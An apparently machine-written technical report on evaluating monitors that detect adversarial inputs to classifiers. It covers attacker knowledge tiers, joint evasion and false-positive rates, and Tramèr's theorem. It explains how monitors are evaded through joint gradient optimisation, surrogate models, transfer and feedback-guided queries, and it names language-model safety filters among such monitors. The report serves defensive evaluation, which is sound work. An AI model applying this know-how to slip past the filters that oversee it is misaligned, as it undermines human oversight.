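# Threat Models for Monitored Classifiers: What Attackers Know and How Evasion Is Measured

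## The parts of a monitored classifier and the basic rates

A monitored classifier is a machine-learning classifier paired with a monitor, a second component that flags inputs or users that look like attacks. Malware scanners, image-moderation systems and the safety filters around language models can all take this form. Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a classifier mislabel it. Most attempts to build classifiers that label such inputs correctly failed, so researchers turned to detecting the altered inputs and rejecting them, as Carlini and Wagner recount in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). How well detection works depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the monitor, and the percentages that papers report for it are easy to confuse.

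### Classifier, monitor and threshold

Suppose an online marketplace bans photographs of firearms. Its classifier, f, receives an uploaded photo x, scores the labels "permitted" and "prohibited", and returns the label with the higher score. The monitor, g, receives the same photo and returns a number that is higher the more the photo resembles an attack. The marketplace chooses a threshold φ. If g(x) exceeds φ, the monitor flags the photo, and the marketplace ignores the classifier's label and either rejects the photo or passes it to a human reviewer.

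The classifier and the monitor have different jobs. An unaltered photo of a rifle breaks the marketplace's rules but is not an attack in the sense used here. The classifier is supposed to catch it, and it counts as benign for the monitor.

The simplest monitor is a second classifier. Its designer generates attack images, mixes them with unmodified ones and trains a network to tell the two apart. The monitor can also be built into the original classifier, as in one design that Carlini and Wagner examined, which added an "adversarial" label to the usual ones.

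Other monitors examine the classifier's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes between receiving the photo and returning a label. They do this because an altered photo may look normal but still produce unusual activations. One such test measures how close the photo's activations in the last hidden layer are to those of training images with the same label. The monitor flags the photo if none are close.

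A monitor can also look for disagreement between outputs. It may run several models on the same photo, or run one model many times while randomly switching off some of its units, a technique called dropout. An untouched photo should get much the same answer each time, but an attack that only just causes an error may fail when the model or its active units change. Carlini and Wagner ran a monitor of this kind with 30 passes per image and scored each image by the variance of the outputs, which is zero when every pass agrees.

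Finally, a monitor may be stateful, meaning that it keeps a record of queries and judges an account's history instead of one photo at a time. A single upload might look harmless, but by the two thousandth near-copy from the same account, the pattern looks suspicious.

### How an attacker alters an input

The marketplace's attacker has a photo of a rifle, x, and wants to get it past f. The photo must still advertise the rifle, so the attacker needs an altered copy, x′, that people still see as the same picture but f labels "permitted". Such a copy is called an adversarial example, usually defined as an x′ that f labels wrongly and whose distance from x is within a limit ε, the perturbation budget. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do, a distinction that matters only when there are more than two labels.

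Distance can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance over all the pixels together, and ℓ0 is the number of pixels changed. A common ℓ∞ budget for small images is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Such budgets make less sense for malware, because the attacker can rewrite as much of the file as he likes as long as the program still does its damage. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that pixel budgets match real threats imperfectly. They defend using them by arguing that a system that fails under this narrow rule will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. A good result within a pixel budget is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a system that passes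 may still fail under more realistic rules.

The efficient way to find x′ is to use gradients. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and calculus gives, for every pixel, the rate at which a small change to that pixel would raise or lower the score for "permitted". The full list of these rates is the gradient. In a standard attack, projected gradient descent, the attacker starts from the original photo and repeats one step:

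xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ − α ∇L(f, xᵢ, t))

L is the loss, a number that measures how far f is from giving the label t that the attacker wants, and ∇L is its gradient. The attacker changes each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and α sets the step size. Π then moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

With a monitor, x′ must also keep g(x′) at or below φ. An attacker who can compute gradients for both the classifier and the monitor can pursue both aims in one search, which is called joint optimisation. Attacking both takes little computing. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers and monitors together on a single graphics processor in a few minutes for small images and a few hours for large ones.

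Computing exact gradients requires the model's parameters, which the marketplace does not publish. The attacker can instead query the model with many slightly different photos and work out from the responses which changes help. This is slow, and it produces the kind of query history that a stateful monitor examines. Alternatively, the attacker can train a surrogate, their own model that stands in for the hidden one, and compute gradients on that. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example built against one model also fools another, even when the two have different designs and training data.

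Carlini and Wagner measured the effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They split the training images in half, trained one classifier on each half, and gave the attacker full access to the first only. Images built against the first classifier fooled the second 98% of the time. This required larger alterations, with a mean ℓ2 distance of 5.1, compared with 2.05 when they attacked an undefended network directly. The surrogate had the same design as its target and training data of the same size and quality, so 98% is closer to an upper limit than to what an outsider should expect, but hiding a classifier's parameters still protects it less than it first appears to.

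### Outcomes and rates

An attack on the marketplace can end in three ways that matter to the operator. It can fail because f still labels the rifle "prohibited", it can fool f but get flagged by the monitor, or it can fool f without being flagged, in which case the rifle goes on sale.

Suppose that attackers submit 1,000 altered photos. Of these, 900 fool the classifier, and the monitor flags 810 of the 900. The detection rate among successful attacks is 810/900, or 90%. The remaining 90 photos fool the classifier and escape the monitor, so the joint evasion rate, which counts them against all attempts, is 90/1,000, or 9%. The two figures are connected:

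joint evasion rate = share that fool f × (1 − detection rate among those) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

A more robust classifier would lower the joint evasion rate with no change to the monitor. If only 300 of the 1,000 photos had fooled f, a monitor with the same 90% detection rate would have missed 30 of them, for a joint evasion rate of 3%.

The term "detection rate" is ambiguous because the monitor also scores the 100 photos that failed to fool f, and a paper may count those as well. The monitor's detection rate over all attacks is 81% if it flags none of those 100 photos and 91% if it flags all of them, but the same 90 rifles are on sale either way. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which attacks it covers.

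The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the monitor flags. It measures the monitor's burden on honest users, and it changes with the threshold. In this example, the marketplace also receives 10,000 benign uploads, and g returns scores between 0 and 1. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold φ | Benign uploads flagged | False-positive rate | Successful attacks flagged | Joint evasion rate |
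|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,000 of 10,000 | 20% | 882 of 900 (98%) | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 500 of 10,000 | 5% | 810 of 900 (90%) | 9% |
| 0.8 | 100 of 10,000 | 1% | 630 of 900 (70%) | 27% |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate uploads. A monitor that flags every upload has a joint evasion rate of zero, but it also blocks every legitimate seller. A joint evasion rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. Bryniarski and colleagues combine the two in SR@N, the attack success rate when the threshold gives a false-positive rate of N%. In the table, SR@5 is 9% and SR@1 is 27%. The paper reports SR@5 because many earlier papers had used 5%. It also reports SR@50, which it describes as an extreme upper bound because a monitor at that setting rejects half of all legitimate traffic.

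SR@N does not show which component stopped the failed attacks. An SR@5 of 94% can mean that 6% of the attacks failed to fool the classifier and the monitor caught nothing, or that every attack fooled the classifier and the monitor caught 6%. An operator deciding which component to repair needs a separate count for each.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a monitor's performance at every threshold. Each threshold is a point, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. The table gives three of these points, with detection rates of 70%, 90%, and 98% at false-positive rates of 1%, 5%, and 20%. A monitor that guessed at random would trace the diagonal, while a good monitor's curve rises steeply at the left edge. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for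 random guessing. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, counting a tie as half.

The AUC can mislead because it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. When Bryniarski and colleagues attacked one published monitor, its ROC curve rose above the diagonal only at false-positive rates above 70%. A working service needs a low false-positive rate, and the rarer attacks are among ordinary uploads, the lower that rate must be.

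Real figures can be much worse than the invented ones. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a monitor that reads inner-layer activations, and against a strong attack their best version detected 81% of adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 28%. At that rate, the marketplace's monitor would flag 2,800 of the 10,000 benign uploads. The same design had detected 99% of adversarial images from two simpler attacks. A detection rate therefore depends on both the monitor and the attacks used to test it, and the choice of attacks can matter as much as the monitor's design.

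### Kerckhoffs's principle

Which attacks belong in the test depends on what the attacker knows, and an old rule in computer security is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By the system he meant the tables, code books and mechanical devices that many people had to carry and might lose in an engagement. The key could stay secret because the correspondents could memorise it and change it at will. Claude Shannon later stated the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) draws the wider lesson that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy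 to replace.

Under the principle, the marketplace should expect attackers to learn that its classifier is monitored and how the monitor works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adopts the principle as the guiding rule for testing defences, and allows a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A defender can keep randomness secret if it is drawn afresh for each input, but not a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker can recover that by subtraction.

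It is less clear whether a monitor's trained parameters count as part of the method or as a key. They resemble a key in that the designer can keep them secret while publishing the method. But changing them requires retraining, and an attacker may succeed without learning them if attacks built on another model transfer. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), a study of network traffic monitors, grants that the trained model may be harder to obtain than the algorithm. It still assumes the attacker has the model, because anyone who eavesdrops on the protected application can collect nearly the same training data. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) makes a similar assumption because detector designs are often public and attackers can infer or steal those that are not.

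Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, since the attacker must first work out what is there, but they object to secrecy as the main protection. Their objection is especially strong for classifiers. Cryptographers can often prove, under stated conditions, that a cipher with a public design is secure, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable information-theoretic proofs. A monitor's success against attackers who did not know about it may therefore be due in large part to their ignorance, and the rates alone cannot show how much.

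An evaluation therefore needs a threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, permitted changes and budget. The marketplace's attacker may be unaware of the monitor, know its general type, see only its verdicts, or know all its parameters. The joint evasion rate of 9% could be accurate for an attacker who is unaware of the monitor but far too low for one who knows all its parameters.

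## What attackers know, what they can access and how they optimise

Researchers usually sort attackers into tiers by their knowledge of the monitor. The tiers are useful, but papers name them inconsistently, and a single name often lumps together separate assumptions about what attackers know, what the system reveals to them and how they search for an input that evades the monitor.

### The four attackers

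An unaware attacker does not know that a monitor exists. On the marketplace, he searches for an altered rifle photo that f labels "permitted" and uploads the first one he finds, without considering whether g will flag it. Much of the literature calls him a zero-knowledge attacker, which is misleading because he usually knows a great deal about the classifier. In the definition Carlini and Wagner use, he builds adversarial examples on the unsecured classifier and is unaware only of the monitor. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) is more explicit. Its defence combines the outputs of many classifiers, each trained on differently transformed images, and its zero-knowledge attacker knows the exact architecture and parameters of the undefended model.

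Carlini and Wagner give the attacker the classifier's parameters so that they can measure how much security the monitor adds. If those parameters were also secret, an attack might fail because the attacker could not fool the classifier, and the failure would be wrongly attributed to the monitor. This approach doesn't work when the classifier and the monitor are one network, as in the design with an extra "adversarial" label. For such designs, Carlini and Wagner compare an attack on the original classifier with an attack on the combined network, both made without the parameters.

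A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of monitor he faces but not its trained parameters. Carlini and Wagner assume he also knows how the defender trained it, but not the exact training data. He might have read an article by the marketplace's engineers describing their test on hidden-layer activations. He can collect similar photos, train a surrogate monitor the same way, and look for a rifle photo that passes it. The attack works only if that photo also passes the real monitor.

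A query attacker learns about the system only from its responses. He uploads a photo, sees whether the marketplace lists it, changes it and tries again. How much he learns depends on what the marketplace reveals. If every rejected photo gets the same message, he cannot tell whether f labelled it "prohibited" or g flagged it. A message such as "held for review" would reveal the monitor's verdict, and a risk score would show him which small changes helped. Carlini and Wagner's scheme does not include this attacker. He needs a separate tier because his knowledge grows during the attack and the operator can watch him acquire it.

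A full-knowledge attacker, also called perfect-knowledge, white-box or omniscient, has every parameter of the classifier and the monitor, including the threshold φ. He can test photos on his own copy of the system as often as he likes and upload only one that passes. He can also compute gradients for both components and optimise a photo against them jointly.

### Separating knowledge, access and optimisation

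Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the monitor before the attack. Access is what they can obtain from the system, or from a copy of it, during the attack. They may get verdicts, scores, gradients or nothing. Optimisation is how they search for an adversarial input. They can run a generic attack on the classifier alone, attack a surrogate and rely on transfer, use the system's responses to guide the search, or optimise against the classifier and the monitor jointly.

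In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of paper that organises earlier work), Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) use a threat model with seven separate entries: the attacker's role, objective, capability, knowledge of the data, knowledge of the model, interaction and optimisation. Under interaction, they list no access, a single query, a fixed number of queries and unlimited queries. A single query is a realistic limit for malware that gets one chance to evade the classifier on a victim's computer. They also record whether each response contains only a label, the scores of the top few labels or all the scores.

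Knowledge, access and optimisation need to be distinguished because papers combine them in unexpected ways. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on monitors for water distribution systems. These monitors learn how sensor readings normally vary together and raise an alarm when new readings do not fit. The paper's "white box" attacker knows the monitor's model and thresholds. He uses coordinate descent, adjusting one reading at a time, and checks the results against the monitor. The "black box" attacker knows little more than that the monitor uses deep learning, and he cannot query it because a failed attempt might raise the alarm. But he can eavesdrop on the plant's traffic and use that data to train a neural network that turns suspicious readings into normal-looking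 ones within milliseconds.

The changes an attacker is permitted to make are a separate consideration. Erba and colleagues found that replaying old sensor readings, which security researchers commonly regard as a very strong attack, increased the number of alarms when the attacker controlled less than 95% of the readings, because the replayed values no longer matched the genuine ones.

A threat model can also assume that an attacker knows about a defence but does not optimise against it. *Omni* (Shu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) defends malware and network-intrusion classifiers with an ensemble, a group of models that vote on each input. Its threat model assumes that the attacker knows the target model and learns about any defence in place, but it excludes attacks designed for that defence. In the experiments, the attacks target the single best-performing model, while the ensemble consists of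 other models chosen because their settings differ from the target's. An attacker who knows about a defence but ignores it produces the same inputs as one who has never heard of it, so these results belong with those for unaware attackers.

In the white-box test from the ATHENA experiments, the attacker knew the whole ensemble and built images to fool it, many of them heavily distorted. Meng and colleagues then ran a separate adversarial-example detector on the white-box images for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and it caught 89.8% of them. The attacker's search did not account for this detector, so the 89.8% is a detection rate against an attacker unaware of the monitor, even though the test was white-box for the ensemble.

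The usual combinations are as follows.

| Attacker | Knows about the monitor | Can access | Usual test | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Nothing | The classifier, usually with gradients | Generic attack on the classifier alone | The monitor catches attacks that make no attempt to avoid it |
| Limited-knowledge | Its type and often its training method | Usually the classifier's gradients, but not the monitor | Joint optimisation against a surrogate, then a transfer test | Attacks built on that surrogate do not transfer well |
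| Query | Only what the responses reveal | Verdicts or scores, up to a query limit | Search guided by feedback | The system resists that search within that number of queries |
| Full-knowledge | Everything, including parameters and threshold | Gradients of both components | Joint optimisation | The system resists a well-informed attack, if the attack was a competent one |

### The origin of the tiers and the confusion over labels

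Carlini and Wagner credit Biggio and colleagues for their three types of attacker. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues had distinguished perfect from limited knowledge of a classifier. Carlini and Wagner applied this idea to a classifier with a detector attached and defined each type by what the attacker knows about the detector, so their zero-knowledge attacker can have every parameter of the classifier.

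Other researchers divided knowledge more finely. Šrndić and Laskov, who attacked a detector of malicious PDF files in 2014, considered separately whether the attacker knew its features, training data and classifier. In 2018, Suciu and colleagues proposed the FAIL model, named for features, algorithm, instances (the training data) and leverage (the set of features the attacker can change). Erba and colleagues took a similar list from an earlier taxonomy, covering the training data, features, learning algorithm and trained parameters. They grouped the data with the features and the algorithm with the parameters, because an eavesdropper may collect many sensor readings without learning anything about the detector.

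The finer lists show that the limited-knowledge tier groups together very different attackers. It includes both a rival marketplace that knows only that g examines activations and a former employee who left with the training photos. The employee can build a much closer surrogate, so a low evasion rate for the rival is little evidence that the employee's would also be low.

"Black-box" and "white-box" are even less reliable as descriptions. In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022), Alam, Datta and colleagues use a second classifier as the monitor. In one version, they train it on images whose blocks have been shuffled, so that an attack on the original classifier is less likely to fool both. They take their threat models from Carlini and Wagner, but they call the attacker who is unaware of the monitor "black-box", even though this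 attacker builds examples on the unprotected classifier. Shu and colleagues call the same kind of attack "white-box".

| Work | Label | Relation to the classifier | Relation to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Zero-knowledge | Builds examples on it | Unaware of it |
| Alam and colleagues | Black-box | Builds examples on it | Unaware of it |
| Shu and colleagues | White-box, non-adaptive | Knows its internals | May know of it, but does not target it |
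| Meng and colleagues | Black-box | Trains a substitute from its labels | Knows that one exists, but not its design |
| Carlini and Wagner | Black-box, or limited-knowledge | Has it, if the detector is a separate model | Knows its type and training method |
| Erba and colleagues | Black-box | Does not apply, because the detector is the target | Knows that it uses deep learning, but cannot query it |

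A "black-box" attacker may not know about the monitor, may know only that one exists, or may know its design well. The attacker may be able to send thousands of queries or none. In the ATHENA experiments, the attacker trained substitute models on 1,000 to 5,000 labelled answers from the target, and Meng and colleagues also provided the original model's exact architecture and training settings. Black-box results from that paper and from Alam and colleagues measure different things, so comparing their percentages reveals little about which defence is better.

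### The dispute over "adaptive"

Researchers who study adversarial examples usually call an attack adaptive if it was designed for the specific defence under test. Carlini and Wagner use the word this way for their full-knowledge attack. Duddu and colleagues object that machine-learning researchers are misusing an established term from security research, where an adaptive attacker changes later queries in response to earlier answers. Security researchers assume by default that an attacker knows the defence, so this knowledge needs no special name. Duddu and colleagues call an attacker who lacks it "naïve".

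They cite older uses of the term in cryptography, including Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on an RSA encryption standard. The attacker sends a server a series of altered ciphertexts, choosing each new one based on the server's responses to the earlier ones.

An attack can be adaptive in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose an attacker has stolen the marketplace's monitor. He designs a joint attack for it on his own computer and uploads one finished photo. His attack is adaptive in the machine-learning sense, but not in the security sense, because he has not reacted to any response from the marketplace. Another attacker runs a standard query search that he would use on any website, and adjusts his photo after every rejection. He is adaptive in the security sense, although he has designed nothing for this monitor.

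Duddu and colleagues have a good case for their usage, which keeps feedback separate from knowledge and makes ignorance of the defence the unusual assumption that a paper has to justify. But neither "adaptive" in the security sense nor "naïve" describes an attacker who knows the defence and still runs a standard attack. The Omni threat model shows that knowing about a defence is different from designing an attack for it. Evaluations of monitors need a word for attacks designed against the defence, and "adaptive" has that meaning in most of the literature and in this report. An attack that reacts to responses is better described as guided by feedback.

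### Ranking attackers by their information

The tiers appear to rank attackers by how much they know, with the unaware attacker at the bottom. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) uses order theory, the mathematics of ranking, to determine when one attacker knows at least as much as another. It represents each piece of information as an oracle, which answers queries. One oracle returns the classifier's parameters, another its scores for a submitted image, and another only the winning label. The score and label oracles also record how many queries remain, so the query limit is part of the attacker's description.

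An oracle dominates another if its answers make the other's unnecessary. The basic rules are:

- If both answers are single values, the first oracle dominates when an efficient algorithm can compute the second answer from the first. (The formal condition is probabilistic polynomial time, which allows random choices and limits how fast the running time grows with the size of the input.)
- An exact answer dominates a list of possibilities that contains it.
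- A shorter list of possibilities dominates a longer one that includes all its entries.

If the answers have several parts, every part of the weaker oracle's answer must be dominated by some part of the stronger one's.

Scores dominate labels because an attacker who has all the scores can find the label by picking the highest. Parameters dominate scores because an attacker who has the parameters can run the model to get the scores. The ranking is only a partial order, however, because some pairs, such as knowledge of the architecture and access to scores, cannot be ranked. The architecture alone does not determine what score the model will give a particular photo, and many architectures could have produced a limited set of scores. For such pairs, Fenaux and Kerschbaum define a combined oracle that returns both answers.

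A separate ranking describes what attackers know about the defence. An attacker with full awareness, the highest level, knows the defence algorithm and its parameters. An attacker with partial awareness knows the algorithm but not the parameters of the particular copy in use. Fenaux and Kerschbaum add an attacker with partial inside information, who knows only a set of defences that might be in place. Full and partial awareness correspond to the full-knowledge and limited-knowledge tiers.

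The query attacker does not fit into this sequence. Suppose he has the marketplace's verdicts on 500 photos but does not know how the monitor works, while a limited-knowledge attacker knows the design but cannot send queries. Neither attacker's information can replace the other's, because the design without the parameters does not give the verdict on a particular photo, and many designs are compatible with the same 500 verdicts. The query attacker and the typical unaware attacker cannot be ranked either, because the query attacker has the system's verdicts and the unaware attacker has the classifier's gradients. The full-knowledge attacker ranks above all three.

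Fenaux and Kerschbaum also describe an attack as a game, which shows how incomplete knowledge hurts the attacker. The defender has a test, D, meant to separate benign inputs from adversarial ones, and the attacker has his own version, D′. He generates candidates until one passes D′, then submits it. The defender runs D, and the attacker loses if D flags the input. If it passes, the classifier labels it, and he wins only if he gets the label he wanted, or any wrong label in an untargeted attack. If D′ is identical to D, any input that passes D′ will also pass D, but if D′ is only a good imitation, D can still flag an input that passed D′.

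The order shows which attackers know more, but not how much the extra knowledge helps them. The survey part of the paper compares published attacks on undefended classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One attack used the target's training data and training function, but only a list of possible architectures, and succeeded 93.48% of the time on average. Another used the target's parameters and succeeded 97.1% of the time. Neither set of information ranks above the other in the order, yet the success rates are close. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that knowledge of the data and training can largely make up for missing knowledge of the model. They caution that none of the transfer attacks they studied had been run against a defended model, so the same may not hold when a monitor is present. None of the 83 recent attack papers they gathered used any information about a defence.

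### What a result at one tier implies about another

Carlini and Wagner describe the unaware attack as a test that any defence should pass easily, and say a defence that fails it will also fail the harder tests. Meng and colleagues repeat the argument. The reasoning is that an attacker can ignore information he does not need. If an unaware attacker gets rifle photos past the marketplace, a full-knowledge attacker can get them through with the same attack.

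This can be stated more exactly. Let K be the information and access that one attacker has, and let K′ include all of K and possibly more. Let V(K) be the highest joint evasion rate that any attack can achieve with K. Then

V(K) ≤ V(K′)

because every attack available with K is also available with K′. The better-informed attack may take far longer to run, but this does not affect the inequality, since the attacker can always fall back on the cheap one.

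The inequality requires both attackers to have the same goal, the same permitted changes and the same threshold to beat, and it requires K′ to include all of K. A monitor that fails against an unaware attacker with the classifier's gradients may still work against a query attacker who sees only whether his photo was listed, because without the gradients he may be unable to find the photos that evade the monitor.

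The rate must also be the joint evasion rate, because the detection rate can rise even when more attacks succeed. Suppose an unaware attacker fools the classifier with 100 of 1,000 photos and the monitor flags 50 of those. The detection rate is 50% and the joint evasion rate is 5%. A better-informed attacker fools the classifier with 800 of 1,000 photos, and the monitor flags 480 of those. The detection rate rises to 60%, but 320 rifle photos now get past both the classifier and the monitor, so the joint evasion rate is 32%.

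An experiment measures R, the success rate of a particular attack, rather than V(K) itself, so it shows only that R ≤ V(K). This lower bound also applies to stronger attackers. If an unaware attack succeeds 30% of the time, the best full-knowledge attack must succeed at least as often, although the particular full-knowledge attack that a paper runs may do worse.

The argument in the other direction, that a black-box attack will fail if the white-box attack fails, is much less secure. Carlini and Wagner make this argument too, but it holds only for the best white-box attack. A particular white-box attack may fail because its designer chose a poor loss function, a danger they stress, and a less informed attacker with a better method may then succeed. A low R for a full-knowledge attack therefore puts no upper limit on what other attacks can achieve at any tier.

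In published results, attacks that use more information do not always succeed more often. In the comparison by Fenaux and Kerschbaum, the order was exactly reversed. Against undefended ImageNet classifiers, an attack that used only labels succeeded 99.49% of the time, one that used scores 98.5%, and one that used the parameters 97.1%. These results come from different papers, which measured the size of the alterations in different ways, so they do not show that knowledge harms an attacker. Among the attacks without the parameters, one that used more information than the others fooled a classifier 19.14% of the time, while another fooled the same classifier 87.46% of the time. The less successful attack could change every pixel by a small amount, whereas the other could change up to 1,024 pixels completely.

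The same problem can arise within a single paper. In the ATHENA experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the white-box attack fooled the ensemble with 7.4% of its images under a tight limit on alterations and 71.8% under a much looser one. The attacker's knowledge was the same in both cases, but the time per image rose from under 2 seconds to 34. In the zero-knowledge tests, one attack caused an error rate of 34.64%. That test differed from the one that gave 7.4% in its attack, its limit on alterations and its way of combining the ensemble's outputs, so the higher rate does not show that the defence works better against an attacker who knows all about it.

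An evaluator can avoid some of these reversals by giving the better-informed attacker every attack that the less informed one used. Suppose the unaware attack gets 90 of 1,000 photos past the marketplace and a new joint attack gets 40 through, 10 of which are among the original 90. The joint attack alone would give a full-knowledge evasion rate of 4%, lower than the unaware attacker's 9%. But a full-knowledge attacker can test both versions of each photo on his own copy of the system and upload whichever one passes, so he gets 120 photos through, or 12%. This is still a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better attack. An upper bound would require a proof that covers every attack the threat model permits.

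## Mathematical limits on detecting a fully informed attacker

Mathematical arguments can cover attacks that nobody has tried. Some cast doubt on a claimed detection rate by showing that it would imply something very unlikely. Others show that no monitor can do much to detect attacks that look like ordinary inputs.

### Robust risk with detection

The most general of these arguments comes from Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He treats the classifier and its monitor as one system, here called h. On the marketplace, h(x) is the label f(x) unless the monitor flags the photo, in which case h(x) is ⊥, a symbol for rejection. For a photo x with true label y, the system fails if it mislabels or rejects the untouched photo, or if some altered copy x′ within distance ε gets a wrong label without being rejected. The share of photos on which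 it fails is its robust risk with detection:

R_det(h, ε) = Pr[ h(x) ≠ y, or h(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Here d measures distance, and the probability is over photos drawn from ordinary traffic. Robust accuracy with detection is one minus this risk. An ordinary classifier cannot reject anything, so its robust risk is the share of photos for which at least one copy within ε gets a wrong label.

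Suppose h rejects or mislabels 60 of 1,000 untouched photos, and 90 of the other 940 have at least one altered copy that evades both components. The robust risk with detection is 150/1,000, or 15%. Rejecting an untouched photo counts as a failure, so a designer cannot get a good score by rejecting everything. The 90 photos with evading copies count even if finding those copies would take impractically long. The measure is therefore an upper bound on the joint evasion rate of a full-knowledge attacker who starts from the same photos and has the same budget ε.

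### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr proves that anyone with a system whose robust risk with detection is β at distance ε can build from it an ordinary classifier whose robust risk is at most β at distance ε/2. The new classifier, k, never rejects a photo. Given a photo x′ that may have been altered, it works as follows:

1. Compute h(x′). If the result is a label, return it.
2. If h rejects x′, search the images within ε/2 of x′ for any image z that h accepts, and return h(z).
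3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

To prove the theorem, take a photo x on which h does not fail at distance ε, and let x′ be any copy within ε/2 of it. If h gives x′ a label, the label must be y, because x′ is well within ε of x. If h rejects x′, the search in step 2 will find something, since x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and h labels it correctly. The search may stop at a different image z, but the triangle inequality limits how far z can be from the original:

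d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Since h accepts z and never gives a wrong label within ε of x, it must label z as y, so k returns y for every copy within ε/2 of x. This means k safely handles at ε/2 every photo that h safely handles at ε, so k's robust risk is at most β. Its error rate on untouched photos is also no higher than h's, because k returns the same label as h whenever h accepts the photo.

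The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. A receiver corrects a damaged message by finding the nearest valid one, much as k searches for a nearby image that h accepts.

The attacker's difficulty is searching for an image that will be accepted. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 colour values. If each can move by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are up to 9^3,072 candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Using gradients, the attacker might find an accepted image quickly, but gradients cannot guarantee success.

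### Why an impractical classifier matters

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. One team claims a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255, and another claims a system with a reject option that has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Specialists would immediately doubt the first claim, because the best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone had reached about 79% at 4/255 when Tramèr wrote in 2022. The second claim is harder to judge because detection has a reputation for being easier. But the theorem implies that the second team's system would yield a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, the same result the first team claims.

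This classifier needs more computing than anyone has. If unlimited computing makes robust classification easy, the implication is unremarkable. Tramèr cannot rule this out, but he gives reasons to doubt it. For one artificial classification task, Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that greater robustness requires more training data, however much computing is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images. The errors appear on new images, so the classifier seems to lack data rather than computing. The classifier k needs no more training data than h did, and it uses its extra computing only when it labels a photo.

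The theorem can therefore be used to test whether a detection claim is plausible. If the claim implies a classifier far better than any known one, either its designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or the claim is wrong. The test depends on the best classifier at the time, so anyone applying it to a new monitor has to update the 79% figure first.

### The converse and certified detection

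The theorem also has a converse. Given an ordinary classifier k whose robust risk at ε/2 is β, Tramèr builds a system h whose robust risk with detection at ε is at most β. For an image x′, h computes the label k(x′) and then searches the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that k labels differently. If it finds one, h rejects x′. Otherwise it returns k(x′).

If k correctly labels every copy within ε/2 of a photo x, the system h accepts x, because the search finds no disagreement. The system also never gives a wrong label to any x′ within ε of x. The midpoint between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both, so k labels it correctly. If h labels x′, k gives that same label to everything within ε/2 of x′, including the midpoint, so the label is correct.

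Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but this step requires the midpoint to exist. It exists for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but may not for ℓ0, which counts changed pixels. For example, if two images differ in three pixels, no image is one and a half pixels away from both.

The converse lowers accuracy on untouched photos. If k labels a photo correctly but some copy within ε/2 gets another label, h rejects the photo even though nobody has altered it. The accuracy of h on clean photos is therefore only the robust accuracy of k. If k were right on 95% of untouched photos and robust on 79%, h would accept and correctly label only 79% of them. At least 16% of honest uploads would be false positives, far too many for the marketplace.

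Certified classifiers make a version of this construction practical. A certification method tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label everywhere within a stated distance of a given input. The system can accept the input if the proof succeeds and reject it if the proof fails. This avoids checking the images one by one. However, it may reject more inputs than the exhaustive search would, because a proof can fail even when all nearby inputs get the same label.

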